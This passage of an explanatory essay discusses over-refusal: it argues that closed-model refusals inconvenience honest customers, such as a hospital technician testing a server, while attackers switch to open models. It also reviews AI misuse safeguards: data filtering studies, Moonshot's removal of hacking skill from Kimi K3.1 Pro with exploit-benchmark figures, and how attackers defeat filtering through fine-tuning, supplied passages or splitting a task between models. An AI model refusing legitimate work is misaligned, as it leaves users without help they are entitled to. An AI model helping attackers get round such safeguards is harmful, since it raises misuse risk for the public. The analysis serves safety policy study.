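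The 10,000 steps of hostile training took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The relatively harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000.

The method also leaves several gaps:

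- **Supplied knowledge.** When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of a filtered model, it answered well. An agent that can search the web may find such passages for itself. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this.
- **Combined attacks.** No model withstood hostile training together with a supplied passage, even with both defences.
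- **Harmful tendencies.** Filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for behaviour that requires no special knowledge.

The models were also small and weak by current standards, and nobody tested whether they could help with an actual weapon. The researchers tried teaching the models false biology as a further safeguard, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering and often increased the knowledge they were trying to suppress.

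A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied to it, and a closed provider can take advantage of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving such a model access to a database of dual-use biology only when it is working for trusted users. This would apply tiered authorisation to knowledge, and anyone else who jailbroke the model could extract much less.

Filtering whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text, because one dangerous paragraph can condemn a long textbook. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To express the effect, let C be the computation spent on a filtered model, and C₀ the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

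C / C₀

For the largest models, the figure was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. It grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, although nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical content filtered out learned medical refusals better than unfiltered models did. A developer may therefore be able to combine filtering with refusal training without weakening either. Earlier work on toxic text had found something closer to what one might expect, that a model is bad at recognising requests it should refuse when it knows nothing about the subject.

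### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In October 2026, Moonshot AI published an unusually direct measurement of what removal achieves. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's (2026) summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking ability rose steadily during that training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

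Moonshot's test gives an agent a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and three attempts to write an exploit that runs code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
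| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. An attacker would then need about 28% more attempts on average, which is a minor inconvenience for someone who can keep running a free model.

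The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably has two causes. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning of training, while K3.1 Pro started from K3 and kept whatever K3 had already learned. Second, a model that knows how to write and debug software can work out much about exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between harmful and useful skills as an unsolved problem for data filtering. Moonshot's figures don't show how easily someone could train the missing skill back in.

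Moonshot argues that open-weight models should not advance what AI can do in hacking, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. It adds that defenders benefit too, for example when checking old, unreviewed code. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison because it is based on an internal test. The principle also limits only relative danger, so it would permit ever more capable open models as long as closed ones stayed ahead.

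### Do open models make refusals in closed ones pointless?

An attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the task. The Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs did this after one model kept refusing. On this view, a closed model's refusals inconvenience honest customers and send attackers to other models.

How far this is true depends on the alternative. Let V be an attacker's chance of success with an unprotected closed model, and U the chance with the best open model that the attacker can actually run. Refusals that hold completely lower the chance from V to U, so they prevent

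V − U

or nothing if U is at least as large as V. If V is 40% and U is 10%, refusals prevent three quarters of the successes. If U is 35%, they prevent an eighth.

The capability gap keeps U below V. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute made this estimate before it tested Kimi K3. It also warns that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

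Even a few months' delay before open models catch up can help defenders against hacking. Suppose a new closed model can find a set of software flaws, and defenders fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. They will have fixed 59% of the flaws if an open model can find them four months later, and 79% if it takes seven months. The delay helps less if customers are slow to install the repairs, or if the closed model's restrictions keep defenders from using it. It also helps less in biology, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched like software.

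Friction lowers U further for people with little skill or money. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, far more than an ordinary computer can run. The owner of the 2,000 hijacked televisions, who struggled to improve a simple program, would probably struggle to run K3 too. But someone else can solve the problem once and rent out the result, and smaller models keep improving. Friction is therefore a weaker protection than the capability gap against anyone willing to search for these alternatives.

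It is also unclear how much harm capable open models have caused so far. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence of serious damage. Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

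A month is too short to settle the question, since victims may take longer than that to discover a break-in. But if Lambert is right, strict refusals are hard to justify in closed models too, because the capability they restrict does little damage even when anyone can download it.

Attackers can also split a task between models, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed. A better open model can do more of the harmful parts, so the closed model's refusals cover less of the task.

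But some people who ask for harmful help won't look for another model if they are refused. A teenager asking a familiar chatbot about extreme dieting, or someone who turns violent in the middle of an argument, is unlikely to download a replacement. U is close to zero for these users, whatever open models can do. The hospital technician's request is at the other extreme. If a free model can write the same program equally well, a refusal does little to stop the robber, and the technician still has to find another way to test the server.
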